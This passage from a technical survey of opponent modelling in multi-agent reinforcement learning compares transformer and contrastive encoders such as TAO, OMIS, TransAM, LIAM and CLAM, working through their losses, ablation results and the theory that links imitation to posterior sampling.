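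Another option is to add a token that corresponds to no event and use its output as the summary. The network learns what this token should take from each part of the trajectory. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a token to group similar behaviours, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It puts the token at the beginning of the sequence, which would not work with an ordinary causal mask because the first position could attend only to itself.

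In its second stage, TAO keeps the outputs for all 100 opponent steps instead of compressing the history into a single vector. It passes them through cross-attention to the network that chooses the controlled agent's actions. The formula is the same as before, except that the queries come from the controlled agent's last 20 steps, while the keys and values come from the opponent's history. Since each output has 32 entries, the control network has access to 3,200 numbers about the opponent instead of 32.

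This matters when different parts of the history are relevant at different times. The two football opponents, for example, differ only in what they do once they have the ball. As soon as the opponent gets the ball, the control network can give most weight to earlier steps in which the opponent had it. In an average over 100 steps, a few such steps would have little effect unless the encoder had already carried their information into many of the other outputs.

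OMIS processes the earlier episodes and the current one in the same causal network, with no separate read-out. Three small output layers then use the result at the latest state to choose the agent's action, predict the opponent's action and estimate the state's value. This result can be seen as a representation of the opponent, but it isn't trained to be a general description of the opponent, and part of it concerns the agent's own prospects.

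### How much the choices matter in TransAM

Wallace and colleagues compare the full TransAM with three variants in cooperative navigation. One averages the encoder's outputs, another uses fused tokens, and the third predicts only the other agents' actions, not their observations. Action accuracy is the percentage of the other agents' actions that the decoder predicts correctly. Returns in this task are always negative, so values closer to zero are better.

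| Version | Return | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full TransAM | −48.76 | 85.72% |
| Averaged outputs | −49.37 | 61.67% |
| Fused tokens | −48.94 | 78.68% |
| Actions predicted, observations not | −49.93 | 72.08% |

The full model does best on both measures, but accuracy varies far more than return. Averaging lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points and return by only 0.61. The version that averages predicts actions worst, but the version trained only on actions earns the lowest return.

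The table has no error bars, so the differences in return could reflect chance variation between training runs. Fusing the tokens changes the return by just 0.18. Even the largest difference, 1.17, is hard to judge, because the agents have to travel to the landmarks and part of the negative return is therefore unavoidable. Results for an agent that has no model of the others, and for one that receives their actual observations and actions, would give a better sense of scale, but the table includes neither.

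Wallace and colleagues conclude from the poor result for averaging that recent steps are more informative for identifying the other agents' policies. A simpler explanation is that averaging over the trajectory blurs the other agents' current positions. The decoder has to predict what those agents are observing and doing now from the agent representation alone, so its predictions should get worse even if the average describes their policies well. The comparison also doesn't separate recent evidence from old evidence, because the latest output can draw on the entire window.

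Averaging suits the decoder's task in TAO better. The decoder receives the opponent's current observation separately, and the averaged vector comes from a different trajectory of the same opponent, so the average only has to capture how the opponent behaves in general. Whether averaging is a good read-out therefore depends partly on the training task, and TransAM's result is only weak evidence against using it in TAO.

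Several things could explain why the return hardly changes. TransAM's policy receives the current observation directly, and in the standard version of cooperative navigation this includes the other agents' positions, so an agent may be able to choose a free landmark without predicting the others' next moves. Wallace and colleagues also list an LSTM layer in their reinforcement-learning set-up. If the TransAM policy includes this layer, the policy has its own memory and may retain information that a poor read-out loses. Finally, better predictions raise the return only if they change the agent's actions, as the left-or-right example showed.

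Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2024) presented an earlier version of the method, with similarly uneven results, in the workshop paper *Opponent Transformer*. Their transformer reads the agent's local trajectory and predicts each opponent's trajectory. They reported better opponent modelling than the alternatives, but described the returns more cautiously as "competitive or superior".

The ablations support using the latest output and separate tokens for predicting the other agents' current actions in cooperative navigation. They provide much weaker evidence about return, and none about games in which the other agents are often out of sight, where the encoder would probably matter more.

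### What attention maps can show

Researchers often plot attention weights to examine what a transformer has learned. Jing and colleagues plot the weights that TAO's control network gives to the 100 steps of opponent history, for each of the five opponents used in training, over the last 20 steps of an episode. The weights concentrate on certain positions, which differ between opponents, and each opponent's pattern stays much the same throughout the 20 steps. Even attention would give every position a weight of 0.01. The colour scale of the plots reaches 0.1 in the football game and 0.2 in the game with landmarks, so some positions appear to get ten or twenty times that weight.

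The OMIS experiments give similar results for ten training opponents in predator-prey, level-based foraging and Overcooked. Here the plots show the weights on the 30 tokens that describe earlier episodes. Jing and colleagues also correlate the weights at different time steps. The correlations are strong for the same opponent and generally weaker between opponents, although the weights for some pairs of opponents are correlated too. They take this as further evidence that OMIS can represent opponents' policies.

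The maps fit that interpretation, but a network that had not identified anyone's policy could produce similar ones. Both methods collect the opponent's history from earlier episodes. In OMIS, the notation for this history has no time index, which suggests that it stays the same throughout the episode. If so, the network processes the same 30 tokens at each of the 20 steps, and we would expect it to weight them similarly. We would also expect the patterns to differ between opponents, because their histories differ.

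A more informative test would compare several histories of the same opponent, because attention that stays at the same positions within one episode doesn't show whether the network identifies opponents by their characteristic behaviour. Both methods sample fragments from past episodes, so the twelfth position may show an opponent chasing the ball in one sample and defending its goal in another. If the network does identify opponents by their behaviour, it should attend to that behaviour wherever it appears in a new sample.

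A high weight also does not necessarily mean a large contribution, because the output depends on the values too. Suppose the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, as in the foraging example, and the corresponding values are 0.1, 4 and 0. The first moment then contributes about 0.08 to the output and the second about 0.43. The second moment contributes more than five times as much as the first, despite having about a seventh of the weight, so someone looking only at a map of the weights would be wrong about which moment mattered most.

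In TAO, three encoder blocks mix information between steps before the control network receives the opponent's history. The output at step 60, for example, may mostly contain information from step 45, so a high attention weight on step 60 doesn't prove that the opponent's behaviour at that step was important.

To find out whether the network uses the pattern, researchers would have to change the input and see how the agent's actions change. They could remove the few tokens with the highest weights and compare the effect with removing the same number at random. They could also give the agent the history of opponent A while it plays against opponent B. If it then played the best response to A, that would show that the history determines which opponent it prepares for. Jing and colleagues report that OMIS performs worse without any information from earlier episodes. This shows that the information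 as a whole is useful, but doesn't test whether the tokens with the highest weights are the ones that matter.

Wallace and colleagues argue that TransAM can identify the key moments in an interaction, but they do not publish attention maps or remove individual moments to test this. Their ablations compare whole designs, and none replaces the encoder's attention with a simpler way of combining the steps.

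## Training the representation to describe the other agent

The encoder's training affects which moments of the history it uses, because training changes the network's weights only in directions that lower its loss. If the loss does not depend on the other agent, the representation may describe the food, the walls and the controlled agent's position but contain little about the other agent.

### What an encoder learns from reward alone

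The simplest option is to give the encoder no loss of its own and let the policy's training adjust it. Information about the other agent then enters the representation only if it raises the return, and this signal can be weak. In the left-or-right example, knowing the partner from the start adds only 0.1 points per step. The reward at each step is either 0 or 1, so the average over 24 steps typically varies by about that much by chance. A loss for predicting the partner's actions gives feedback about the partner at every step, regardless of the reward.

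Reward is sometimes enough, as it was for Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen agents that could direct their partners.

Jing and colleagues measured what a dedicated loss for representing opponents adds to TAO. In the full method, the encoder first learns to represent opponents, and then the whole network learns to copy good responses to them. A second version skips the first stage, so its encoder learns only from the copying. Against five opponents that both versions had met in training, the full method averaged 105.6 points in the game with landmarks and the second version 69.3. In football, they averaged 0.51 and 0.46. With a different selection of training opponents, the full method scored 33.5 against the second version's 25.9 in the landmark game, and 0.43 against 0.41 in football.

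Adding a prediction task is not enough if the agent can do it without inferring anything hidden about the other agent. Papoudakis and colleagues tested a version of LIAM that predicted the controlled agent's own next observation and action. In the game of hidden colours, this version earned the lowest returns of the seven they compared. The game may exaggerate the difference, because the controlled agent's colour appears only in the other agent's observations, which this version never has to predict.

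### Reconstructing what the others observe and do

In LIAM and TransAM, a decoder receives the representation zₜ at each step (Eₜ in TransAM's notation) and predicts the modelled agents' current observation o⁻ₜ and action a⁻ₜ. LIAM's reconstruction loss, averaged over the H steps of an episode, is

L = (1/H) Σₜ [ (ô⁻ₜ − o⁻ₜ)² − log q(a⁻ₜ | zₜ) ]

where ô⁻ₜ is the predicted observation and q(a⁻ₜ | zₜ) is the probability that the decoder gave to the action the other agent actually took. The first term is the squared error and the second is the cross-entropy. TransAM uses the same two terms and averages the action term over the other agents. Since zₜ comes only from the controlled agent's own history, the encoder has to infer from that history what the others are seeing and doing. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, because the policy needs only zₜ.

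The two terms handle uncertainty differently. Suppose the other forager is out of sight and equally likely to be two squares east or two squares west. Predicting either position gives an average squared error of 8, while predicting the midpoint, where the forager never is, gives 4. Training on squared error therefore teaches the decoder to predict the average of the possibilities. For the action term, the decoder outputs a separate probability for each action, so it can represent several possible actions without averaging them. The loss is 0.22 if the decoder gave the action taken a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. When an item is coded as 0 or 1, the average is the probability that the item is 1, which is why the three colour scores in the LIAM example all started near 0.3.

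The decoder's inputs also affect what the representation contains. Papoudakis and colleagues note that a decoder with access to the modelled agent's previous observation could copy the controlled agent's colour from it, so the encoder would not have to infer the colour. They prefer to give the decoder only the representation, even though this makes reconstructions less accurate.

As a result, LIAM's representation mixes information about the other agent's policy with information about the situation, as TransAM's does. When Papoudakis and colleagues plotted LIAM's representations at step 20 of the hidden-colours game, episodes with the same policy formed clusters, but each policy appeared in more than one cluster. They suspect that the separate clusters reflect different colours and messages.

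Leaving either the observations or the actions out of the loss lowered LIAM's returns in this game. The result for observations is unsurprising when the other agent observes the fact that the controlled agent needs. It is weaker evidence for games where the other agents see nothing important that the controlled agent can't see.

Reconstruction cannot work when the agent's own history contains no information about the other agents. It can also lead the representation to encode irrelevant details. Most pixels in an image have nothing to do with the other agent's behaviour, but the loss weights every pixel equally. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore suggest a contrastive loss for images.

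The method also needs recordings of what the other agents observed and did, but only during training. These recordings are easy to make with simulated partners. Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they are much harder to get with people, because the agent has no access to what a person perceives.

### Imitating the same policy in another episode

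A different task makes the representation describe the policy more than the moment. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, take two episodes, e₁ and e₂, played by the same agent. The encoder f turns e₂ into a vector, and a second network uses this vector to predict the agent's actions in e₁:

L = −E[ Σ log q(a | o, f(e₂)) ]

The sum runs over the observations and actions in e₁, and E averages over agents and pairs of episodes. Knowing where the agent stood in e₂ does not help predict its actions in e₁, so f(e₂) has to capture habits that carry over between episodes. The second network receives the current observation o directly, so f(e₂) doesn't need to describe the situation in e₁. This method is called conditional imitation, and TAO's generative loss has the same form.

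The training data must include the modelled agent's observations and actions, with episodes grouped by policy. Grover and colleagues' method does not require the agent's rewards or access to its network.

Conditional imitation can miss a difference between agents that rarely shows in their actions. For example, the two football opponents behave alike until they have the ball. Suppose each has it on 5% of steps and then chooses between two actions, with one opponent always taking the first and the other always taking the second. A network that cannot tell them apart gives each action probability 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the loss on those steps but only 0.035 to the average loss per step. Separating the two opponents therefore reduces the training loss only slightly, although the controlled agent may need quite different defences against them.

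### Contrastive learning

A contrastive loss works on the vectors directly. For one trajectory in a training batch, it compares the trajectory's vector with those of the others, one of which is the match:

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity to the match, the sum runs over all the other trajectories, including the match, and τ is a number called the temperature. The fraction is the same softmax as in attention and can be seen as the probability of picking the match from the batch.

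Suppose the similarity is 2 for the matching trajectory and 1 and 0 for two others, at temperature 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the match's share is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If all three were equally similar, the loss would be 1.10. Training raises the similarity to the match and lowers the other two in proportion to their shares, 0.24 and 0.09, so the largest reduction is for the trajectory that is easiest to mistake for the match. Halving the temperature gives shares of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, with a loss of 0.14, and concentrates the reduction even more on that trajectory.

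TAO's discriminative loss treats two trajectories as a match if they come from the same opponent policy. It measures similarity by the dot product of their averaged vectors, and when a batch contains several matches, it averages the loss over them. The two football opponents count as different even if they rarely behave differently, so this loss can push the encoder to tell them apart, which imitation does not, but only if the trajectories show the difference.

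Grover and colleagues use a triplet loss for the same purpose. It takes a reference episode, another episode by the same agent at distance d₊, and an episode by a different agent at distance d₋:

L = (1 + exp(d₋ − d₊))⁻²

If the two distances are equal, the loss is 0.25. If the same agent's episode is at distance 1 and the other agent's is at distance 3, the loss falls to about 0.014.

Two other methods define a match without policy labels. CARL, a baseline in the LIAM experiments, matches the controlled agent's trajectory with the modelled agent's trajectory from the same episode, using a separate recurrent encoder for each. CLAM, by Ma and colleagues, matches two windows cut from the same sequence of the controlled agent's observations.

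| Method | What counts as a match | Extra data needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | Two trajectories of the same opponent policy | Opponent's trajectories and policy labels |
| CARL | The two agents' trajectories from one episode | Modelled agent's trajectories |
| CLAM | Two windows of the controlled agent's observations from one episode | None |

CLAM blanks out some of the steps in one of the two windows, so the encoder has to recognise the episode from incomplete evidence. The encoder is a transformer, and a learned token gathers its outputs into one vector. To test what the vectors contained, Ma and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network to identify which of ten predator teams the controlled agent was facing. The network's accuracy rose from 10% (chance) at the start of an episode to about 60% at step 10, close to 80% at step 20 and over 90% at the end.

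The encoder had therefore learned a good deal about the predators without any data from them. The loss did not guarantee this. With ten equally likely teams, about a tenth of the trajectories that CLAM pushes away from a given trajectory come from the same team. The two windows of a match also share everything that stays constant during an episode, such as the positions of obstacles, and the encoder could lower its loss by recognising those. The vectors for two of the teams overlapped, and Ma and colleagues found that these teams behaved similarly.

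A common measure of such clusters is the average distance between vectors of the same policy divided by the average distance between vectors of different policies. Lower is better, and 1 means no clustering. CLAM's ratio was 0.74 at the end of an episode, compared with 0.79 without the blanked-out steps and 0.82 when plain averaging replaced the learned token.

### Classifying the policy

If policy labels are available, a network can also learn to predict the label. The loss is −log q(k), where q(k) is the probability the network gives to the correct policy k. In the left-or-right example, a perfect classifier would output the right-hand column of the table. Papoudakis and colleagues tested this approach with a recurrent network that reads the controlled agent's observations and actions. The network estimates which policy the modelled agent is following and passes that estimate to the controlled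 agent's policy. Training the network requires the labels but not the modelled agent's trajectories.

In the hidden-colours game, the classifier's returns came close to LIAM's. The policies there use different messages for the same colour, which makes them easy to tell apart. In level-based foraging and predator-prey, the classifier could not separate the policies, and its returns were lower.

Even an accurate label leaves out information the agent may need, such as where a hidden forager is now or whether two policies are similar enough to call for the same response. A policy from outside the list has no correct label, so a classifier can only spread its probability over the policies it knows, and the resulting distribution may or may not describe the new policy usefully.

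### Hiding whole agents

*MA2E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts masked autoencoding, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. During training, it hides all the data of some randomly chosen agents from the whole team's trajectories and trains a transformer to recover everyone's observations and actions, using the squared error averaged over agents and time steps as the loss. During play, each agent hides every trajectory except its own and uses the transformer to fill in the rest. When training hides all but one agent, the task is nearly the same as LIAM's, but the network also trains with two or more trajectories visible.

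Unlike LIAM, MA2E keeps its decoder after training. The recovered trajectories pass through another attention layer and then into the agent's decision network.

In StarCraft combat, the main test environment, hiding whole agents worked better than hiding random items. With random hiding, the network can often fill a gap from the same agent's previous or next step. It can't do this during play, when everything about the other agents is missing. Kang and colleagues also measured how well one agent inferred another's observations in a battle of three units against five. Training reduced the error in distances by 64% and the error in health by 28%. Positions are probably easier to infer because two nearby agents see many of the same units.

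Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the inferences may be useless when the agents' fields of view do not overlap. The method also has difficulty with a changing number of agents. It is further limited for modelling unfamiliar agents, because the teammates all learn together and the training data contain no alternative partners to tell apart. The network may learn where its teammates are and what they see without learning to recognise different policies.

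### Does contrastive learning keep too little?

CARL earned lower returns than LIAM, and Papoudakis and colleagues argue that CARL's vectors contained less information. In level-based foraging, the controlled agent may see the other agent's position. The other agent's observation also includes that position, so the position alone is enough to match the two trajectories. Once the encoder has learned to represent it, representing anything else does little to reduce CARL's loss. LIAM's reconstruction loss still penalises every other error in the predicted observation and action.

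The results for TAO seem to show the opposite. Jing and colleagues removed each of its two representation losses in turn. The version with only the discriminative loss did better than the version with only the generative loss in almost every test, though neither matched the version with both. They suggest that the agent's ability to tell opponents apart matters more than its ability to simulate them.

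The argument against CARL does not apply to TAO, although their contrastive losses use the same formula. CARL's matching pairs come from the same moment of the same episode, so the encoder can identify a match from the shared position. TAO's matching pairs usually come from different episodes, in which the opponent is in different places, so position is a poor clue and the encoder needs something about the opponent that stays the same across episodes. TAO's encoder also receives the opponent's own observations, actions and rewards, whereas CARL's controlled agent has only its own observations and actions.

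An experiment by Wallace and colleagues comes closer to separating these explanations. They applied both of TAO's losses to the controlled agent's own trajectory and trained the encoder alongside the policy. This version predicted the other agents' actions well but earned the lowest returns in most of their four environments. They conclude that the combined losses interfere with the final task. One possible reason is that the contrastive loss pulls together the representations of all moments played against the same policy, which removes details of the current situation that the controlled agent needs. Those details matter less in the original TAO, where the encoder takes the opponent's trajectory as input and the control network receives the current situation separately. But TransAM's policy also receives the current observation directly. Wallace and colleagues also changed the training schedule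 along with the input, and they did not test the contrastive loss alone.

Grover and colleagues tested their losses separately, with the same encoder and the same input. In a wrestling game between four-legged robots, imitation gave slightly tighter clusters than the triplet loss, with ratios of 0.24 and 0.25, although only the triplet loss trains clustering directly. In a game where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, the triplet loss gave tighter clusters, with a ratio of 0.50 against 0.58 for imitation. They then trained new speakers that received a vector describing their listener. Having this vector made far more difference than the choice between the two losses. With listeners from outside the speakers' training, the average reward was −18.99 without the vector, −17.75 with imitation, −17.68 with the triplet loss and −17.20 with both.

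*Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a contrastive transformer with Grover and colleagues' combined method in two small poker games. The transformer reads a player's own trajectory, and two trajectories count as a matching pair if they come from the same policy playing different opponents. One test was to identify which of 500 players had produced a trajectory. Another was to predict the average payoff between two given policies, scored by the reduction in squared error relative to always predicting the mean.

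| Test | Contrastive transformer | Imitation and triplet loss |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the player, Kuhn poker | 47.9% | 25.7% |
| Identifying the player, Leduc poker | 57.8% | 38.9% |
| Predicting payoffs, Kuhn poker | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| Predicting payoffs, Leduc poker | 8.6% | 18.7% |

Chance accuracy in the identification test is 0.2%. The contrastive method was much better at recognising players and worse at predicting how well they would do. The encoders also differ (Grover and colleagues' method uses a simple network and averages its outputs), so the losses may not fully explain the results. But a generally stronger encoder should have done better on both tests, which suggests that the training task affected what the vectors contained. Two players may be easy to tell apart by a habit that doesn't affect how well they do, and a contrastive loss does not discourage the encoder from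 representing that habit.

Differences in matches and inputs can thus account for most of the disagreement. A contrastive loss with matches from different episodes seems useful when the encoder receives the other agent's full trajectory, particularly alongside imitation. The evidence favours reconstruction when an agent has only its own history, with CLAM as the main exception. CLAM earned higher rewards than LIAM in both environments Ma and colleagues tested, but it also replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer, so its advantage may not come from the loss.

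### Training the encoder and the policy together

The representation is useful only once the policy has learned to act on it. LIAM and TransAM both train the policy with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy π(a | o, z), and the critic V(o, z) estimates the return from the current step onwards. Averaged over a batch of steps, the loss is

L = ½ (r + γV(o′, z′) − V(o, z))² − A log π(a | o, z) − βH

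where o′ and z′ are the next observation and representation. The first term trains the critic to agree with the reward plus its own discounted estimate one step later. In the second term, A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and β sets how strongly training encourages such exploration.

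Suppose the critic predicts 5 points, the agent receives 1, and the critic then predicts 6. With γ = 0.99, the new estimate is 1 + 5.94 = 6.94. The simplest version of the advantage is 6.94 − 5 = 1.94, which is positive, so training makes the action more likely. LIAM uses a smoother estimate that combines several steps.

The representation helps the critic as well as the actor. Suppose an episode is worth 10 points with a helpful partner and 4 with an unhelpful one, and both are equally likely. A critic that cannot distinguish them would predict 7, so any action the agent took with the helpful partner would look about 3 points better than expected. The actor would then get credit for being paired with a good partner. A critic that can identify the partner can remove this noise.

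Both z and z′ depend on the encoder's weights, so the actor-critic loss would normally change the encoder too. In LIAM, Papoudakis and colleagues prevent this by stopping the policy's gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, from reaching the encoder. For each batch, the program takes one step to lower the reconstruction loss, then another to lower the actor-critic loss with the representation as a fixed input.

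Wallace and colleagues write that they optimise TransAM's two losses jointly, which leaves open whether the policy's gradients reach the encoder. The program may alternate between the losses, as in LIAM, or add them so that the encoder learns from both. The difference matters when comparing TransAM with LIAM, because an encoder that also learns from reward could gain an advantage unrelated to attention.

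Blocking the gradients protects the encoder from the noise in reinforcement learning, which is greatest early on, when the policy is poor and the critic's estimates are unreliable. But it also prevents the encoder from learning which facts matter for the return. In the left-or-right example, the agent only needs to know whether the probability of partner A is above or below 0.25, but a prediction loss rewards the encoder just as much for distinguishing 0.80 from 0.97. With only a few partners, a representation of 128 numbers probably has room for both the useful and the irrelevant details. In a complex game with many agents, the encoder might use much of its capacity on details that never affect a decision.

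### When the representation moves

Even with gradients blocked, the representation keeps changing while the policy learns to use it. Suppose that early in training a high first entry in the vector means the partner tends to go left, and the policy learns to go right in response. After more encoder training, the same entry may mean something else, and the old response is wrong until the policy adapts. The losses do little to prevent such shifts. A contrastive loss based on dot products doesn't change if all the vectors rotate together, and a reconstruction decoder can adjust to a rotation as it learns.

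The policy also affects the encoder. As the policy improves, the agent goes to different places and sees other agents in new situations, which changes the encoder's training data.

The problem is not always severe. Papoudakis and colleagues train LIAM's encoder and decoder with a learning rate of 0.0007, more than twice the policy's 0.0003, and report that learning was stable. This is probably because the modelled agents' policies are fixed, so the encoder's task changes only when the controlled agent's behaviour does. CLAM adds some protection by using a second copy of its encoder, called a target network, to compute the representations that the agent acts on. Such copies usually change more slowly or less often than the network being trained.

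The alternative is to train the encoder first. TAO trains its encoder on stored trajectories before its control network starts learning, then continues to adjust it in the second stage. Grover and colleagues also train their encoder in advance, then train a new robot wrestler whose policy receives a vector describing its opponent. Wrestlers that used these vectors did better against unfamiliar opponents than one without them. Replacing the opponent's vector with that of a different, randomly chosen opponent reduced performance, which shows that the policy was using the information.

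An encoder trained in advance may also work less well when the same opponents face a new agent. In Grover and colleagues' experiments, vectors computed from old matches among the existing opponents worked better than vectors computed from those opponents' matches with the new wrestler. They suggest that the opponents behave differently against the new wrestler, in ways not covered by the encoder's training.

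MA2E combines the two schedules. Kang and colleagues argue that an untrained network would feed the policy noise, so they first train MA2E on data from agents that act at random, until its error falls below a threshold. They then update it periodically as the policies improve. In the battle of three against five, this combination had the highest win rate. Skipping the early training made results vary widely between runs, but they tended to be better than when the later updates were skipped, probably because agents acting at random produce few of the situations that arise in skilled play. The later updates might matter less with fixed partners, since only the controlled agent's behaviour would change, whereas in MA2E the teammates also change as they learn.

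## Adapting to a new opponent across episodes without retraining

A network's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, because its output also depends on the history in its context window. Retraining it for each new opponent would take many games, and Jing and colleagues point out that the opponent may have switched policy long before the new model is ready. With in-context adaptation, the network's actions can change as soon as it processes a newer record of the opponent. This requires training that pairs records of many opponents with good responses to each.

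### From recorded games to a response

TAO learns entirely from recorded games. Jing and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes against each of five opponents. In 90% of them, the controlled agent followed an approximate best response, a policy trained against that opponent alone with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To imitate the noise in real data, they had the agent use a response meant for one of the other four opponents in the remaining 10%, with 50 episodes for each mismatch.

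The encoder first learns to represent opponents through the imitation and contrastive losses described above. The control network then learns to respond. For each training example, the program takes one recorded episode of the controlled agent against some opponent and, separately, fragments of five of that opponent's episodes. The encoder turns the fragments into 100 vectors, Z, which the control network combines with the agent's own last 20 steps through cross-attention. Those steps take the form of returns-to-go, observations and actions. Training minimises

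L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | yₜ, Z)

where aₜ is the action in the recording and yₜ is the agent's recent history up to its current observation. The loss contains no label for the opponent. But an action that works against one opponent often fails against another, so the network can predict the recorded actions better if it uses Z to work out which opponent the agent was facing.

During play, a window holds the opponent's last C trajectories, with C = 5 in the main experiments. After each episode, the program adds the newest trajectory and drops the oldest. The encoder processes fragments from this window, and the control network attends to the encoder's output while choosing actions. The window starts empty, so in the first episode the agent has only its own observations. In later episodes, the control network still gets information about the opponent's current moves only through the agent's observations,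 because the full record of those moves isn't available until the next episode.

### Why imitation can amount to posterior sampling

Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, TAO is equivalent to posterior sampling. This algorithm deals with uncertainty about the opponent by acting on one guess at a time:

1. Draw one opponent at random, giving each candidate its current probability.
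2. Play an episode with the best response to that opponent.
3. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using what the real opponent did, and return to step 1.

TAO has no component that draws an opponent. The equivalence comes from the training loss, as the left-or-right game shows. Suppose half the recorded games are against A and half against B, and the agent always made the best response: right against A, left against B. Among the records where the opponent's only known action is one left, two thirds come from games against A. If the network gives "right" a probability of q, its average loss on these records is

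−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 2/3. The network therefore goes right with exactly the posterior probability of A. Sampling an action from it gives the same result as drawing an opponent and playing the best response.

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one guess about its opponent and acts on it for the whole episode. The network can reproduce this because its input includes the agent's own recent actions. In the recordings, all of the agent's actions in an episode are usually responses to the same opponent. Once the network has gone right, its input resembles the input of an agent facing A, so it is more likely to go right again.

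Posterior sampling lowers the agent's average score in this game. When the probability of A is 0.67, always going right scores an average of 0.67 points a step, while acting on a random draw from the posterior scores 0.56. After eight lefts and two rights, the averages are 0.79 and 0.77. Random draws help when an agent has to try different responses to learn about its opponent, but here it sees every action whichever response it chooses.

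In a second theorem, Jing and colleagues prove that if the opponent is one of the training policies, the probabilities converge on that policy, or on a group of policies that act identically in the situations that arise. They also show that the opponent's observations and actions can separate policies that the controlled agent's history cannot, since two opponents may act differently and still produce the same observations and rewards for the agent. This advantage is limited, because if two opponents never lead to different outcomes for the agent, the same response is best against both.

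### The nearest seen policy

An unseen opponent matches none of the candidates, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them. The theorem for OMIS, by Jing and colleagues, states that OMIS without its search step then treats the opponent as the seen policy with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from it, and plays the best response to that policy. For an opponent with action probabilities p and a seen policy with action probabilities q, the divergence is

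D(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

averaged over the situations in the record. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows when q gives low probability to actions that the opponent often takes. The order matters, because swapping p and q generally changes the result. (The papers write the two policies the other way round, but the derivation in the TAO paper leads to the order given here.)

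Each action the opponent takes multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that action. Over a long record, the most probable candidate is therefore the one that gives the opponent's actions the highest average log probability, which is also the one with the smallest divergence.

Suppose a third partner, C, goes left with probability 0.55. C's divergence is about 0.16 from A, who goes left with probability 0.8, and about 0.05 from B, who goes left with probability 0.4. The agent will therefore conclude that it is facing B, with typical odds of about 10 to 1 after 20 actions and about 80,000 to 1 after 100.

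The best response to B is to go left, which succeeds against C only 45% of the time. An agent that ignored its partner and always went right would succeed 55% of the time, better than one that settled on B as the theorem predicts. The theorem determines which seen policy the agent settles on, but the return depends on whether the best response to B also works well against C. The agent's near-certainty about B doesn't reveal this problem, because the posterior compares the candidates only with one another. To notice it, the agent would have to check whether B's probabilities fit the record, in which C goes left 55% of the time rather than the 40% expected from B.

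Sometimes there is no nearest policy. Several of TAO's opponents are scripts that always take the shortest path to a target. A strict script of this kind gives probability zero to every other move, so a single detour by a new opponent makes the script's divergence infinite. If all the seen policies were such scripts, a new style of play could make the divergence infinite for all of them.

### How far the assumptions hold

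The proofs assume that the trained network reproduces the probabilities implied by its training data for every possible input. With enough data and capacity, this may be roughly true for the opponents in the recordings. It is much harder to justify for an unseen opponent, because the training data contain no windows from that opponent and so don't directly constrain the network's output. In practice, the network may blend several responses and do better than the nearest-policy rule, or it may produce a response that suits no opponent. OMIS predicted the actions of unseen partners in Overcooked with 64% accuracy, compared with 80% for seen ones.

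The TAO proof also assumes that the observations in the opponent's record do not depend on its policy, so only its actions count as evidence. In most games, an opponent's policy affects what it observes. Suppose two football opponents act identically near the ball, but in the recorded games one is near it on 60% of steps and the other on 20%. A network trained on these games will treat each step near the ball as evidence for the first opponent, at odds of 3 to 1. This speeds up recognition if the opponents visit the same places during play as in the recordings. However, the recordings mostly show them facing a near-best response. An agent that starts with the wrong response may draw its opponent into different positions and misidentify it as a result.

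Some of the test opponents do not fit the proof's description of a policy either. The proof multiplies the probabilities of single actions, each given the current observation. But an opponent that picks a landmark at random and heads for it throughout the episode also acts on that choice, which its current observation may not reveal. A transformer can in principle learn such patterns because it processes consecutive steps, but the proof's formula does not cover them.

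Recognition becomes certain only as the record grows without limit, but TAO's encoder processes only 100 steps of it at a time in the main experiments. That may be too few to tell apart opponents that rarely behave differently, such as the two football opponents that differ only when they have the ball.

### Results in football and the landmark game

Jing and colleagues tested TAO in two games. Markov Soccer is a football game played on a 4 × 7 grid. The agent gets 1 point if it scores, −1 if the opponent scores, and 0 if the game reaches the time limit, so its average return is the share of games won minus the share lost. In Particleworld Adversary, two controlled agents know which of two landmarks is the target, but the opponent does not. The agents earn more by staying close to the target and keeping the opponent away from it, so it helps to cover both landmarks and hide which one is the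 target.

Each test lasted 2,500 episodes. The opponent switched policy every 50 episodes, and the agent received no signal of the switch. The table gives returns averaged over five random seeds for one split of each game's eight opponents into five for training and three held out.

| Method | Football, seen | Football, unseen | Landmarks, seen | Landmarks, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 105.6 | 109.5 |
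| TAO without the first stage | 0.46 | 0.52 | 69.3 | 81.5 |
| LIAM | 0.43 | 0.47 | 83.6 | 60.5 |
| MeLIBA | 0.38 | 0.41 | 72.4 | 48.5 |
| DRON | 0.15 | 0.38 | 94.2 | 20.5 |
| Prompt-DT | 0.48 | 0.36 | 66.9 | −10.1 |

MeLIBA resembles LIAM but represents uncertainty about the opponent as a probability distribution. DRON uses hand-chosen features, which here are the opponent's previous action and how often it has taken each action. The table gives the stronger of DRON's two versions. Prompt-DT is the earlier design that places a stored trajectory segment before the agent's recent history.

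TAO has the highest score in every column, and its lead over the established methods is largest against unseen opponents in the landmark game. It beats LIAM there by 49 points, with standard errors of 2.4 for TAO and 3.5 for LIAM, so chance variation between seeds does not explain the gap. Because the opponents differ in strength, only scores in the same column are comparable, and TAO's higher scores against unseen opponents than seen ones do not show that it plays better against unfamiliar opponents.

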